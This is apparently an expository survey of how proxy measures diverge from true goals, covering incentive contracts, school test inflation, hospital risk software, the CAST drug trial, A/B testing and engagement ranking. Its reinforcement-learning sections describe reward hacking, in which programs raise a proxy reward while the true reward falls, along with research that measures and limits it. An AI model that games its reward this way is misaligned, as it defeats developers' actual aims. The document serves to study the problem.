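$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

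so the cost is $a_1^2 - a_1a_2 + a_2^2$, and effort on either task lowers the cost of the other. The best plan now includes some study: 2/3 of a unit of selling and 1/3 of study, for a surplus of 1/3. Under the distorted measure the worker still does equal amounts of both, and the surplus is at most 1/4. The congruity has risen to 3/4, although neither $d$ nor $y$ has changed.

The general formula is

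$$\hat\varphi = \frac{(d^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}y)^2}{(y^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}y)(d^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}d)} = \frac{2^2}{4 \times \frac43} = \frac34.$$

Budde's discussion paper prints $K$ instead of its inverse in the last term. With the example's numbers, the printed version gives 1, the score for a perfect measure, although this measure loses a quarter of the surplus. Budde also describes the result as the squared cosine of the angle between the best effort and the effort that the measure produces. With the usual product $a \cdot b$, that squared cosine is 0.9. It is 3/4 only if $a^{\mathsf T}Kb$ replaces the usual product, so that distances are measured by the cost of effort.

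Budde concludes from the example that an employer should compare the effort a measure will produce with the effort that would be best. A measure may look very different from the goal and still produce nearly the right work.

Risk complicates the choice further. Pay that depends on a noisy measure depends partly on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for it. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by these two properties, and many problems in designing contracts as trade-offs between them. With independent, equally costly tasks, Budde shows that the surplus is the best attainable surplus multiplied by the congruity and by

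$$\frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2/(y \cdot y)},$$

where $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise.

Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, proves that, of two equally noisy measures, the congruent one is always better only if all tasks are equally difficult and none affects the difficulty of another. Otherwise the best measure gives extra weight to the easier tasks, where the employer can get more effort for the same risk. Suppose one task creates nine times as much value as another but takes a hundred times as much effort, and that $r$ equals the signal-to-noise ratio, $(y \cdot y)/\sigma^2$. By Schnedler's formula, the best measure at that ratio gives the valuable task less than a fifth of the weight of the other one. An employer picking a measure in advance must therefore know how difficult each task is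 for the worker as well as how much value it creates, and workers have good reason to misreport the difficulty.

### Why past correlation is a poor guide

An employer without this information may look in the records for a measure that has moved with value. Baker objects that a measure can correlate well with the goal while nobody is paid on it, but that the correlation can weaken once somebody is.

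The reason is easy to see in the model if value also has its own noise. Suppose a shop's profits and visitor numbers both depend on the weather. While the manager's work stays the same from week to week, sunshine accounts for nearly all the variation in both figures, and their correlation may be close to 1. If the owner then starts paying the manager per visitor, the cheapest way to bring people in may be to give away balloons, which attract families who buy nothing. In the model's terms, $d = (1,0)$, $y = (0,1)$ and the congruity is zero. The correlation was high because the weather affected both figures, but congruity depends on how the manager's actions can affect them.

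The correlation does not always fall. Giving away the same number of balloons every week would leave it unchanged, as uniform inflation does in Gamba and Hennesy's credit model.

### Weights in a test and weights in a conclusion

Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues developed a similar comparison for school tests. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, treat a test as a collection of "performance elements", a deliberately vague term for anything that affects the score or the conclusion people draw from it. If $\zeta$ is the score and $\pi_i$ is how well a pupil does on element $i$, the element's effective test weight is

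$$\lambda_i = \frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial \pi_i},$$

the rise in the score for a small improvement on that element. Its inference weight is its importance to the conclusion, for example that a pupil is good at mathematics. Test weights correspond to $y$ in the economists' model, and inference weights to $d$.

The two sets of weights differ in several ways. In one state test, coordinate geometry counted for far more than the state's standards warranted, because questions meant to test algebra kept using it. Many other elements matter to the conclusion but never appear in the test, and a broad subject has very many of these. Other elements affect the score but should not, such as familiarity with graphs that always slope upwards because the test's writers happen to draw them that way.

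These mismatches do limited harm when little depends on the scores. Pupils who are good at one part of mathematics tend to be good at the rest, so a modest sample of elements represents the whole subject. Once schools are under pressure to raise scores, pupils can improve on the tested elements alone, and the sample is no longer representative.

Teachers can bring this about in two ways, which Koretz and Béguin call reallocation and coaching. A teacher who reallocates drops topics that the test omits and spends the time on topics that it includes. Pupils do get better at those topics, so the score misleads only about the subject as a whole. Coaching exploits details of the test itself. One preparation book for a Massachusetts test noted that questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally have whole-number answers, and advised pupils to rely on triangles with sides in the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13.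 A pupil who follows this advice may do well on Pythagoras questions without understanding the theorem, so coaching can inflate even the score for a single topic.

Nobody has calculated an angle for a test in this way, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Test weights follow from the scoring rules, but Koretz and Béguin say that people specify inference weights vaguely and incompletely, and that these weights are hard to express mathematically. The framework is more useful for showing where to look for inflation than for measuring its size. Researchers have mostly used a second test to do that.

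### The same angle for learning programs

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect points from a reward function. Developers can rarely write down everything they want, so the reward function is usually a proxy. A policy is the program's rule for choosing actions. Its expected total reward is the sum, over every situation and action, of how often the program takes that action in that situation times the points it gets for doing so. This sum has the same form as $d \cdot a$, so the angle between a proxy and the true reward is meaningful here too.

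*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures this angle after removing the part of each reward that no policy can affect. The angle is zero exactly when the proxy and the true reward rank all policies in the same order. The paper uses the angle to explain why true reward often rises at first and then falls as training continues.

Suppose a program divides each hour between useful work, useless work and idling. The true reward is one point for each useful minute. The proxy gives two points for a useful minute, three for a useless one and none for idling. The program starts with 20 minutes of each and shifts its time in whatever direction raises the proxy score fastest.

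| Stage | Useful minutes | Useless minutes | Idle minutes | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Idle time used up | 24 | 36 | 0 | 156 | 24 |
| End of training | 0 | 60 | 0 | 180 | 0 |

At first the program takes time from idling and gives one minute to useful work for every four to useless work, so both rewards rise. Once no idle time is left, the program can raise the proxy only by replacing useful minutes with useless ones. Budde's worker could always add effort, at some disutility, but this program has a fixed hour. In a larger problem, the possible policies form a many-sided solid. Each time training reaches a face of the solid, it has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

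This picture leads to a stopping rule. If developers believe that the angle is at most $\theta$, they should stop when the next step would gain too little proxy reward for the distance it covers:

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert,$$

where $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's reward vector after the same removal. In the example this length is 2.16 and the angle is 79 degrees, so the threshold is 2.12. The proxy gains 2.16 per unit of distance until the idle time runs out and 0.71 afterwards, and the rule stops training at 24 useful minutes, the best point on the route. But developers who were confident that the angle was below 19 degrees would set the threshold under 0.71 and carry on until no useful work remained.

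Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small artificial environments, such as grids with up to 14 squares on a side and random networks with up to 512 states. They made proxies by blending each true reward with a randomly chosen one. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 trials. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any true reward within the angle $\theta$ would fall, even if most of them would still rise. That is a lot of reward to lose to avoid a fall that happened in about a fifth of the trials, and they recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

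### Proxies that nobody could exploit

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. In its example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth two points to the owner.

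Even the proxy with two rooms fails if the robot may choose at random. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten earns an average of 0.9 proxy points and 1.9 true points a day. Cleaning only the attic every day earns 1 of each, so the proxy ranks it higher although the owner is worse off. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when a program may randomise freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

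The definition is very strict, as they acknowledge, because a single pair of policies is enough to disqualify a proxy, even if training would never lead from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser one. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and counts a result as reward hacking only if the trained policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. This definition incorporates Baker's point, since the correlation holds under the base policy but may fail under the trained one.

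### Distances between rewards

Developers used to judge a learned reward function by training a program on it and watching the result. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a bad reward can pass this test. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B, the program will go to A when A is available and to C, the user's last choice, when it isn't.

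They proposed a distance called EPIC that needs no training. It first removes potential shaping, a way of adding and subtracting points for progress that changes the numbers without changing which policy is best. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a sample of moves, and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is the sine of half the angle whose cosine is the correlation, so it is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much true reward the best policy for the proxy can lose, as long as the sample covers the situations that the trained programs will reach. Meeting that condition can create another problem because, as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) observes, EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data,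 where their values are inaccurate.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances that also account for how the environment responds to actions. Karwowski's angle belongs to this family. A small STARC distance guarantees that the worst-case loss of true reward is small, while a large one means that some policy change would cause a large loss without lowering the proxy. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the loss from following the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

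STARC distances are harder to estimate in a continuous environment. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9 instead of 0, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. The estimates still put five rewards in the right order, so developers could use them to choose between proxies, but not to measure the size of a distortion.

Later work has tried to use less information about the true reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a reward function with people's rankings of examples of behaviour. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), it runs from -1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs ranked alike minus the number ranked differently, divided by the total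 number of pairs. A proxy that agrees with a person on nine pairs out of ten therefore scores 0.8. People find it easier to say which of two drives was better than to write a formula for good driving. However, the coefficient covers only the behaviour they were shown, and a program under training may find other behaviour.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, return to Holmström and Milgrom's model and apply it to AI systems. They give each quality of an answer, such as accuracy or pleasantness, a distortion index:

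$$D_i = \lambda\frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\lambda).$$

Here $w_i$ is the quality's true importance, $r_i$ is its weight in the reward, and $\lambda$ is how far the reward, rather than the developers' real aims, drives the system's behaviour. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a quality that the reward overweights by a factor of two has an index of 1.5, and one that it ignores has an index of 0.5. Relative to the ignored quality, the overweighted one would then influence the system's behaviour three times as much as its true importance warrants. Wang and Huang take an index above 1 to mean that the system puts too much effort into a quality. But they also assume that total effort is limited, so a quality with an index slightly above 1 could still get too little effort if the others have much higher indices.

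### Describing the true goal

Wang and Huang's claim that their index is computable before deployment holds for $r_i$, which developers can extract from many reward models using calculus. But $w_i$ has to come from experts or user studies, and $\lambda$ from comparing how the system behaves with and without evaluation.

Every method here needs information about the true goal that the proxy does not provide. Congruity requires $d$, and usually the worker's costs, while Koretz's framework requires inference weights. EPIC and STARC need a true reward to measure from, and Gleave and colleagues admit that one is rarely available outside benchmarks. The stopping rule needs the angle $\theta$ between the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it with expert judgement, which again means asking someone what the goal is. More recent theory has the same problem. *Theoretical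 Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an expression for the true reward lost by training on a proxy, but the expression depends on the difference between the proxy and the gold reward, the stronger scorer that stands in for the truth. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a "proxy gap" by subtracting the proxy from a true objective that they describe as unobserved.

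Still, describing a goal is easier than measuring it. A hospital manager may be able to say that kindness to patients matters half as much as correct treatment, even with no way to record kindness. That would be enough to see that a bonus based only on treatment leaves out something important, and to estimate roughly how much. But the estimate is only as good as the manager's list of tasks and weights, and it leaves out any act that nobody thought to list, like the free balloons.

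The list of possible qualities grows quickly for AI systems that use many tools. Wang and Huang count one for each tool and one for each pair of tools, since the output of one tool may be the wrong input for another. A system with twenty tools therefore has 20 possible qualities for single tools and 190 for pairs.

For developers who cannot describe the true reward at all, Gleave and colleagues suggest training several reward models by different methods, measuring the distances between them, and putting more trust in the largest cluster. Agreement between the models is some evidence that they are right, but models trained on the same people's judgements can share a mistake, as two scores for a teacher can agree because both contain the same bias.

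## Comparing a proxy with the outcome it stands for

When the target quantity is expensive but possible to measure, investigators can measure it in a sample of people and compare the results with the proxy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that are only hard to collect, such as patients' detailed health needs, from targets that nobody can observe, such as who has really committed crimes.

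### Cost in place of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so the systems rely on software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used example. Outsiders rarely see how commercial software works, but these researchers had its inputs, its scores, the quantity it was built to predict and the patients' medical records.

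In machine learning, a model's label is the quantity it learns to predict. Here the developers used a patient's medical spending over the year as the label, in place of the need for care. The choice seemed reasonable because sick people cost more to treat, insurers record costs carefully, and the programmes exist partly to save money.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients who had the same score, using a sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients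 above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatic selections from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An auditor who checked the scores against spending would have missed the problem. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059, so the software predicted spending about equally well for both. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill Black patients were. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel to a doctor or take time off work, and that distrust and discrimination reduce care further.

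They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked as highest risk.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

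The Black share of the group nearly doubles between the first row and the last, although all three models are reasonably good at finding patients who are expensive and ill, and a developer could have defended any of the labels.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors could overrule the software but had corrected much less of the bias. Of the patients who joined the hospital's programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen patients at random at each score level, and 29.2% if it had taken those with the worst predicted health.

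### Holding the proxy fixed

The same procedure works for other proxies. An investigator obtains a measure of the target $T$ that does not come from the proxy $P$, sorts people by their proxy scores, and compares the average target value in two groups, $a$ and $b$, at each score:

$$\Delta(p) = \mathbb{E}[T \mid P = p, a] - \mathbb{E}[T \mid P = p, b].$$

If $\Delta(p)$ is zero everywhere, a given score means the same thing in both groups. The gap matters most around the cut-off, where a small error changes who gets a place.

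Noise can also produce a gap. At a given score, people regress towards the average of their own group, so if the proxy has reliability $r$ and the groups' true averages are $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, noise alone gives

$$\Delta = (1 - r)(\mu_a - \mu_b).$$

With a noisy proxy, the sicker group will look sicker at every score even if the proxy treats everyone alike. In the hospital data, Black patients had 1.9 chronic conditions on average and white patients 1.2, so noise could account for a gap of at most 0.7, but the gap at the cut-off was 1.0. The noise model behind that limit suits counts of illnesses only loosely. Comparing the costs of patients with the same count of illnesses gives better evidence. Noise in costs would leave the two groups' average costs equal, and noise in the count would make the sicker group look more expensive. Black patients cost less, which neither kind of noise can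 explain.

The procedure detects only differences between groups, so $\Delta$ would be zero if the proxy understated everyone's need by the same amount. The hospital study also doesn't measure distortion caused by optimisation, since no patient was trying to raise a score. An investigator could look for such distortion by using the same formula to compare people scored before the proxy began to matter with people scored afterwards. For example, if a test score of 70 goes with less learning than it used to, the score has become inflated.

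When nobody has measured the target, a weaker check is available. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tests whether a model predicts acceptable stand-ins for the target better than it predicts something it should not predict. For a model used in admissions, the stand-ins might be grades or employment after graduation, and the thing it should not predict might be race. After adjusting the errors to make them comparable, the model passes only if its average error is reliably larger for race than for every stand-in. In Coston's admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Coston treats a failure as inconclusive, because the test may miss a real difference. A pass is also limited evidence, since the hospital software might well have passed by predicting cost better than race while still ranking patients by the wrong thing.

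### Diagnoses and blood tests

The number of chronic conditions was a better measure than dollars spent, but it also depends on how much care a patient receives, because someone who seldom sees a doctor gets few diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues checked their result against laboratory values, but doctors order laboratory tests for only some patients.

UK Biobank, a large British research project, avoids this problem because its staff tested the blood of every volunteer who joined between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared those tests with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Among people whose test results were in the diabetic range, 19% had no record of diabetes. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia.

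They then trained models to pick out people without a diagnosis who should have a blood test. Some models learned from recorded diagnoses and others from blood results, but all had the same information about each person. When each model chose 10% of people to test, those trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of kidney disease and 29% fewer of anaemia than those trained on blood results. The model trained on diagnoses was still useful for anaemia, needing 15 tests to find a case, compared with 11 for the model trained on blood results and 33 for random testing.

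A developer without the blood results would probably have judged the models by how well they predicted later diagnoses. For anaemia, that would have been a serious mistake. Of the models trained on four different labels, the one that best predicted diagnoses over the next five years was the worst at finding people who were already anaemic, because it had learned who was likely to get a diagnosis. For diabetes, which British doctors record quickly, later diagnoses were a reasonable substitute for the blood results.

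The bias also sometimes ran against the direction that the American study would suggest. Doctors recorded anaemia more often in non-white participants and in the most deprived ones, even after Jeong and colleagues adjusted for its severity. For diabetes, switching to blood results raised the share of undiagnosed non-white cases that the model found from 32% to 89%. But the model sent 74% of non-white participants without a diagnosis for testing, and only about 3% of those sent had blood results in the diabetic range.

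Even these blood results are imperfect measures of the target. The diabetes test may read higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar, so it could also fail the equal-scores comparison. An abnormal result may also be temporary. Of the people whose first reading was in the anaemic range and who were still undiagnosed at a second visit some years later, only 26% were still in that range.

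### The heart drugs in the CAST trial

Each of these comparisons observes the proxy without trying to change it. An investigator needs an experiment to find out what happens to the target when someone sets out to change the proxy. The best-known example comes from cardiology.

People who have had a heart attack often have extra, irregular heartbeats, which are associated with an almost fourfold increase in deaths from cardiac complications (Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues, 2014, *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*). Encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed these beats, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved the drugs on the assumption that this would save lives.

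The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack reduces deaths. Doctors first tried antiarrhythmic drugs on heart-attack survivors who had at least six irregular beats an hour. A drug suppressed the beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, and the trial then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

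Only patients whose irregular beats had responded to a drug could enter the random comparison, so a failure to act on the proxy cannot explain the harm. Gaming cannot explain it either, since the doctors wanted their patients to live. Irregular beats were a good predictor of who was in danger, perhaps because a damaged heart causes both the beats and the deaths, much as the weather drove both visitors and profits in the example of the shop. Removing them was still unsafe, because the drugs did harm in a way that measurements of heartbeat did not capture.

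CAST's result is limited in the same way. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning against giving the drug to heart-attack survivors with weakened hearts, but objects that doctors extended the warning to patients with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial did not study.

### Prentice's criterion

In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is a measure that stands in for the true outcome of a trial. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed that a measure should qualify only if finding no effect on it lets researchers conclude that there is no effect on the true outcome, and vice versa.

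To make the rule testable, Prentice required that

$$\lambda_T(t;\, S(t), x) = \lambda_T(t;\, S(t)),$$

where $\lambda_T$ is the rate at which patients die (or have whatever event matters) at time $t$, $S(t)$ is the history of the surrogate up to then, and $x$ is the treatment. Once the surrogate's history is known, knowing the treatment must add nothing. If blood pressure is a valid surrogate, patients on a drug and patients on placebo whose blood pressure has followed the same course must die at the same rate. The surrogate must also tell something about the risk of death, since otherwise it could satisfy the equation by being irrelevant.

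Irregular heartbeats fail this test as a proxy for survival. If the drugs had affected survival only by reducing irregular heartbeats, and having fewer of them lowered the risk of death, patients taking the drugs would have died less often than those not taking them.

A surrogate that is valid for one treatment may be unsuitable for another. Blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but Prentice points out that it would be unsuitable for drugs that lower cholesterol. The criterion is also hard to meet for a single treatment. In a trial of screening, for example, advanced breast cancer might be used as a surrogate for death from breast cancer. "Advanced" must be defined broadly enough that women without it run almost no risk of dying, whether or not they had screening, but narrowly enough that women with it face the same risk in both groups.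 Widening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general, and cited a large trial in which blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol all improved without the expected reduction in heart deaths.

Testing the criterion in one trial raises further problems. In a simple version, researchers fit

$$T = \mu + \beta_S Z + \gamma S,$$

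where $Z$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and check whether $\beta_S$, the effect of treatment that remains after allowing for the surrogate, is zero. But a small trial may fail to detect an effect that exists, so weak data make a surrogate look valid. Patients who reach the same surrogate value on different treatments may also differ in other ways, because the trial randomised the treatment and not the surrogate.

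Some statisticians therefore estimate how much of the effect passes through the surrogate. If $\beta$ is the whole effect of treatment on the outcome, the proportion explained is

$$PE = \frac{\beta - \beta_S}{\beta}.$$

If a treatment prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients, and allowing for the surrogate reduces that effect to 3, the proportion explained is 70%. Molenberghs and colleagues warn that the estimate is unstable when the whole effect is small, and that its margin of error is usually wide. It also isn't a true proportion, because it can be negative. The CAST drugs caused about 46 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. If suppressing irregular beats had prevented 5 deaths per 1,000 and the drugs had caused 51 in some other way, the proportion explained would be $(46 - 51)/46$, or about $-11\%$.

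### Checking across many trials

One trial gives a single pair of effects, and a pattern needs many. Molenberghs and colleagues recommend collecting trials that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome. For each trial $i$, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, $\alpha_i$, and on the outcome, $\beta_i$, and then fit a line:

$$\beta_i = \lambda_0 + \lambda_1 \alpha_i + e_i.$$

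The trial-level $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $\beta_i$ that the line accounts for. If it is close to 1, researchers can predict a new treatment's effect on survival from its effect on the surrogate. The intercept $\lambda_0$ should be near zero, because otherwise treatments that do not affect the surrogate still change the outcome. The residual $e_i$ is the part of a treatment's effect on survival that its effect on the surrogate does not predict, which is close to O'Neil's idea of measuring the distortion.

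A separate $R^2$ for individual patients shows whether those with better surrogate values also do better within a trial. It can be high even when the trial-level $R^2$ is low. Researchers who favoured the heart drugs relied on evidence about individuals when they needed evidence about treatment effects.

There are usually too few trials to test a surrogate reliably. Molenberghs and colleagues analysed five trials of the schizophrenia drug risperidone to see whether a 30-item symptom scale could replace the doctor's overall judgement of how much a patient had improved. A line fitted to only five points can fit well by chance. When they grouped the same patients by the 176 investigators who had treated them, the trial-level $R^2$ was much lower, though some investigators had treated only two patients, so their estimates were very noisy. A surrogate that predicts the outcome well across trials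 of existing drugs may also fail for a drug that works in a new way.

### Choosing metrics from past experiments

Online companies run far more experiments than medical researchers. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to a random set of users and compares them with users who see the old version. The company usually cares most about a slow-moving quantity, such as long-term growth or revenue, which the industry calls its north star. Most changes affect the north star too little for a test of ordinary size to detect, so teams look at proxies that respond within days.

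It can be hard to tell whether a change to the short-video platform ShareChat is an improvement, because it might produce fewer but longer sessions, or slightly more skipped videos and slightly more shares. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) proposes using the platform's past experiments to count how often each metric moves when nothing has really changed, stays still when something has, or moves in the wrong direction. CAST exposed the last of these errors, and a company can estimate how often it occurs because it has experiments whose effect on the north star is already clear.

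*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that proxies that respond more readily in the short term tend to be worse at detecting long-term changes in the north star metric. The paper's method looks for proxies that no alternative beats on both short-term sensitivity and detection of long-term changes. The company then chooses among them.

There is a statistical trap in learning from past tests. A test estimates its effects on the proxy and on the north star from the same users. If keen users happen to land in the new version, both figures rise, whether or not the change did anything. The observed covariance between the two estimated effects is therefore

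$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{P}, \hat{Y}) = \mathrm{Cov}(\tau_P, \tau_Y) + \frac{\kappa}{n},$$

where $\tau_P$ and $\tau_Y$ are the true effects on the proxy and the north star, $\kappa$ reflects how the two measures vary together among users, and $n$ is the size of the test. A hundred tests of changes that did nothing at all could make a proxy look excellent. A company can avoid this by estimating the effect on the proxy from half of the users and the effect on the north star from the other half, much as Chetty and colleagues kept the same luck out of their predictions and outcomes.

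*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star (2026)* addresses what to do when the proxy and the north star disagree. Its answer is to launch a change if a weighted average of the two estimated effects, $a\hat{P} + (1-a)\hat{Y}$, is positive. The best weight depends on the size of the test and on how closely true effects on the proxy have followed true effects on the north star in the past. In a simple case, true effects on both follow bell curves centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, and the errors are independent with variances $v_P$ and $v_Y$. The best weight is then

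$$a = \frac{\rho v_Y}{\rho v_Y + 1 + v_P - \rho^2}.$$

If $\rho = 0.6$, a fairly precise proxy with variance $v_P = 0.25$ should get 86% of the weight when combined with a noisy north star with variance $v_Y = 9$. With a hundred times as many users, both variances fall by a factor of a hundred and the proxy's share drops to 8%. A proxy is therefore useful mainly when the experiment is too small to measure the north star precisely.

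If a company starts rewarding teams for raising the proxy, the teams may find kinds of changes that the old experiments never covered. The company would therefore have to keep running some tests large enough to measure the outcome itself.

### Engagement and what users say they want

A north star metric such as growth is also a proxy if the company aims to give users something they value. Social media companies rank posts largely by predicted engagement, meaning actions such as replying, sharing or lingering, but someone may linger on a post they would rather not have seen.

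For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance.

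Overall, people rated the tweets that the ranking chose slightly higher than the recent ones (0.06 standard deviations), but they rated the ranked political tweets lower than the recent political ones (0.18 standard deviations). The ranked political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75). Across all tweets, the ranked ones expressed more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and participants felt worse about that side after reading them (0.17).

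Twitter's randomised experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Together, the two findings show that engagement rose while the value users placed on political tweets fell. The size of the distortion remains unknown because there is no agreed way to convert minutes on Twitter into a rating of a tweet. The small overall gain counts against the claim that engagement ranking simply gives people what they don't want.

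The comparison with recent tweets probably understates the effect of the ranking. People write tweets that they expect the ranking to promote, and follow accounts that it has shown them, so the ranking also influences the chronological feed. The result is also hard to generalise because the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured their feeds at a single moment. Longer experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found no significant effect of the ranking on users' hostility to the other side.

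A more basic objection is that what people say they want is a proxy too. People lose nothing by saying no to a tweet, they may give the answer they think reflects well on them, and they may be tired by the twentieth tweet. To see what would happen if a platform ranked by stated preference instead, Milli and colleagues took each person's pool of about twenty tweets, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and $-1$ for "no", and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because the ranking removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

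A platform that wanted to inform its users or reduce hostility between them would also have reason to distrust that feed. Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced attacks on the other side without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side. This tie-break depends on a judgement about what is good for readers or society, which can't be derived from readers' clicks or survey answers.

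## Checking a high-stakes test against a second test

Every practical measure of learning is a test that samples a subject, so researchers who doubt the scores on a high-stakes test usually compare them with scores on an audit measure, a second test of the same subject whose scores nobody gains much by raising. They are looking for score inflation, a rise in test scores larger than the rise in mastery of the subject.

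In the United States the usual audit measure is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test normally given every two years. It samples about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools for each state, subject and grade, and each pupil answers only part of a large pool of questions. Officials publish results for states and some large cities but not for single schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare a class for it. The states' own tests, by contrast, are taken by almost every pupil, and the results affect how officials treat schools. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, call NAEP "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", because a poor result can still embarrass a state's leaders.

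### Putting two gains on one scale

The two tests use different point scales, so researchers convert each gain into standard deviations. If $\bar{X}_1$ and $\bar{X}_2$ are the average scores in two years and $s_1$ is the standard deviation in the earlier year, the gain is

$$g = \frac{\bar{X}_2 - \bar{X}_1}{s_1}.$$

The estimated distortion is the gain on the state test minus the gain on the audit test. Dividing that difference by the state gain gives the share of the gain that the audit test does not confirm:

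$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{audit}}}{g_{\text{state}}}.$$

If state scores rise by 0.40 standard deviations and audit scores by 0.10, the measured distortion is 0.30, and three quarters of the gain is unconfirmed. The unconfirmed gain may include real learning that the audit test doesn't cover.

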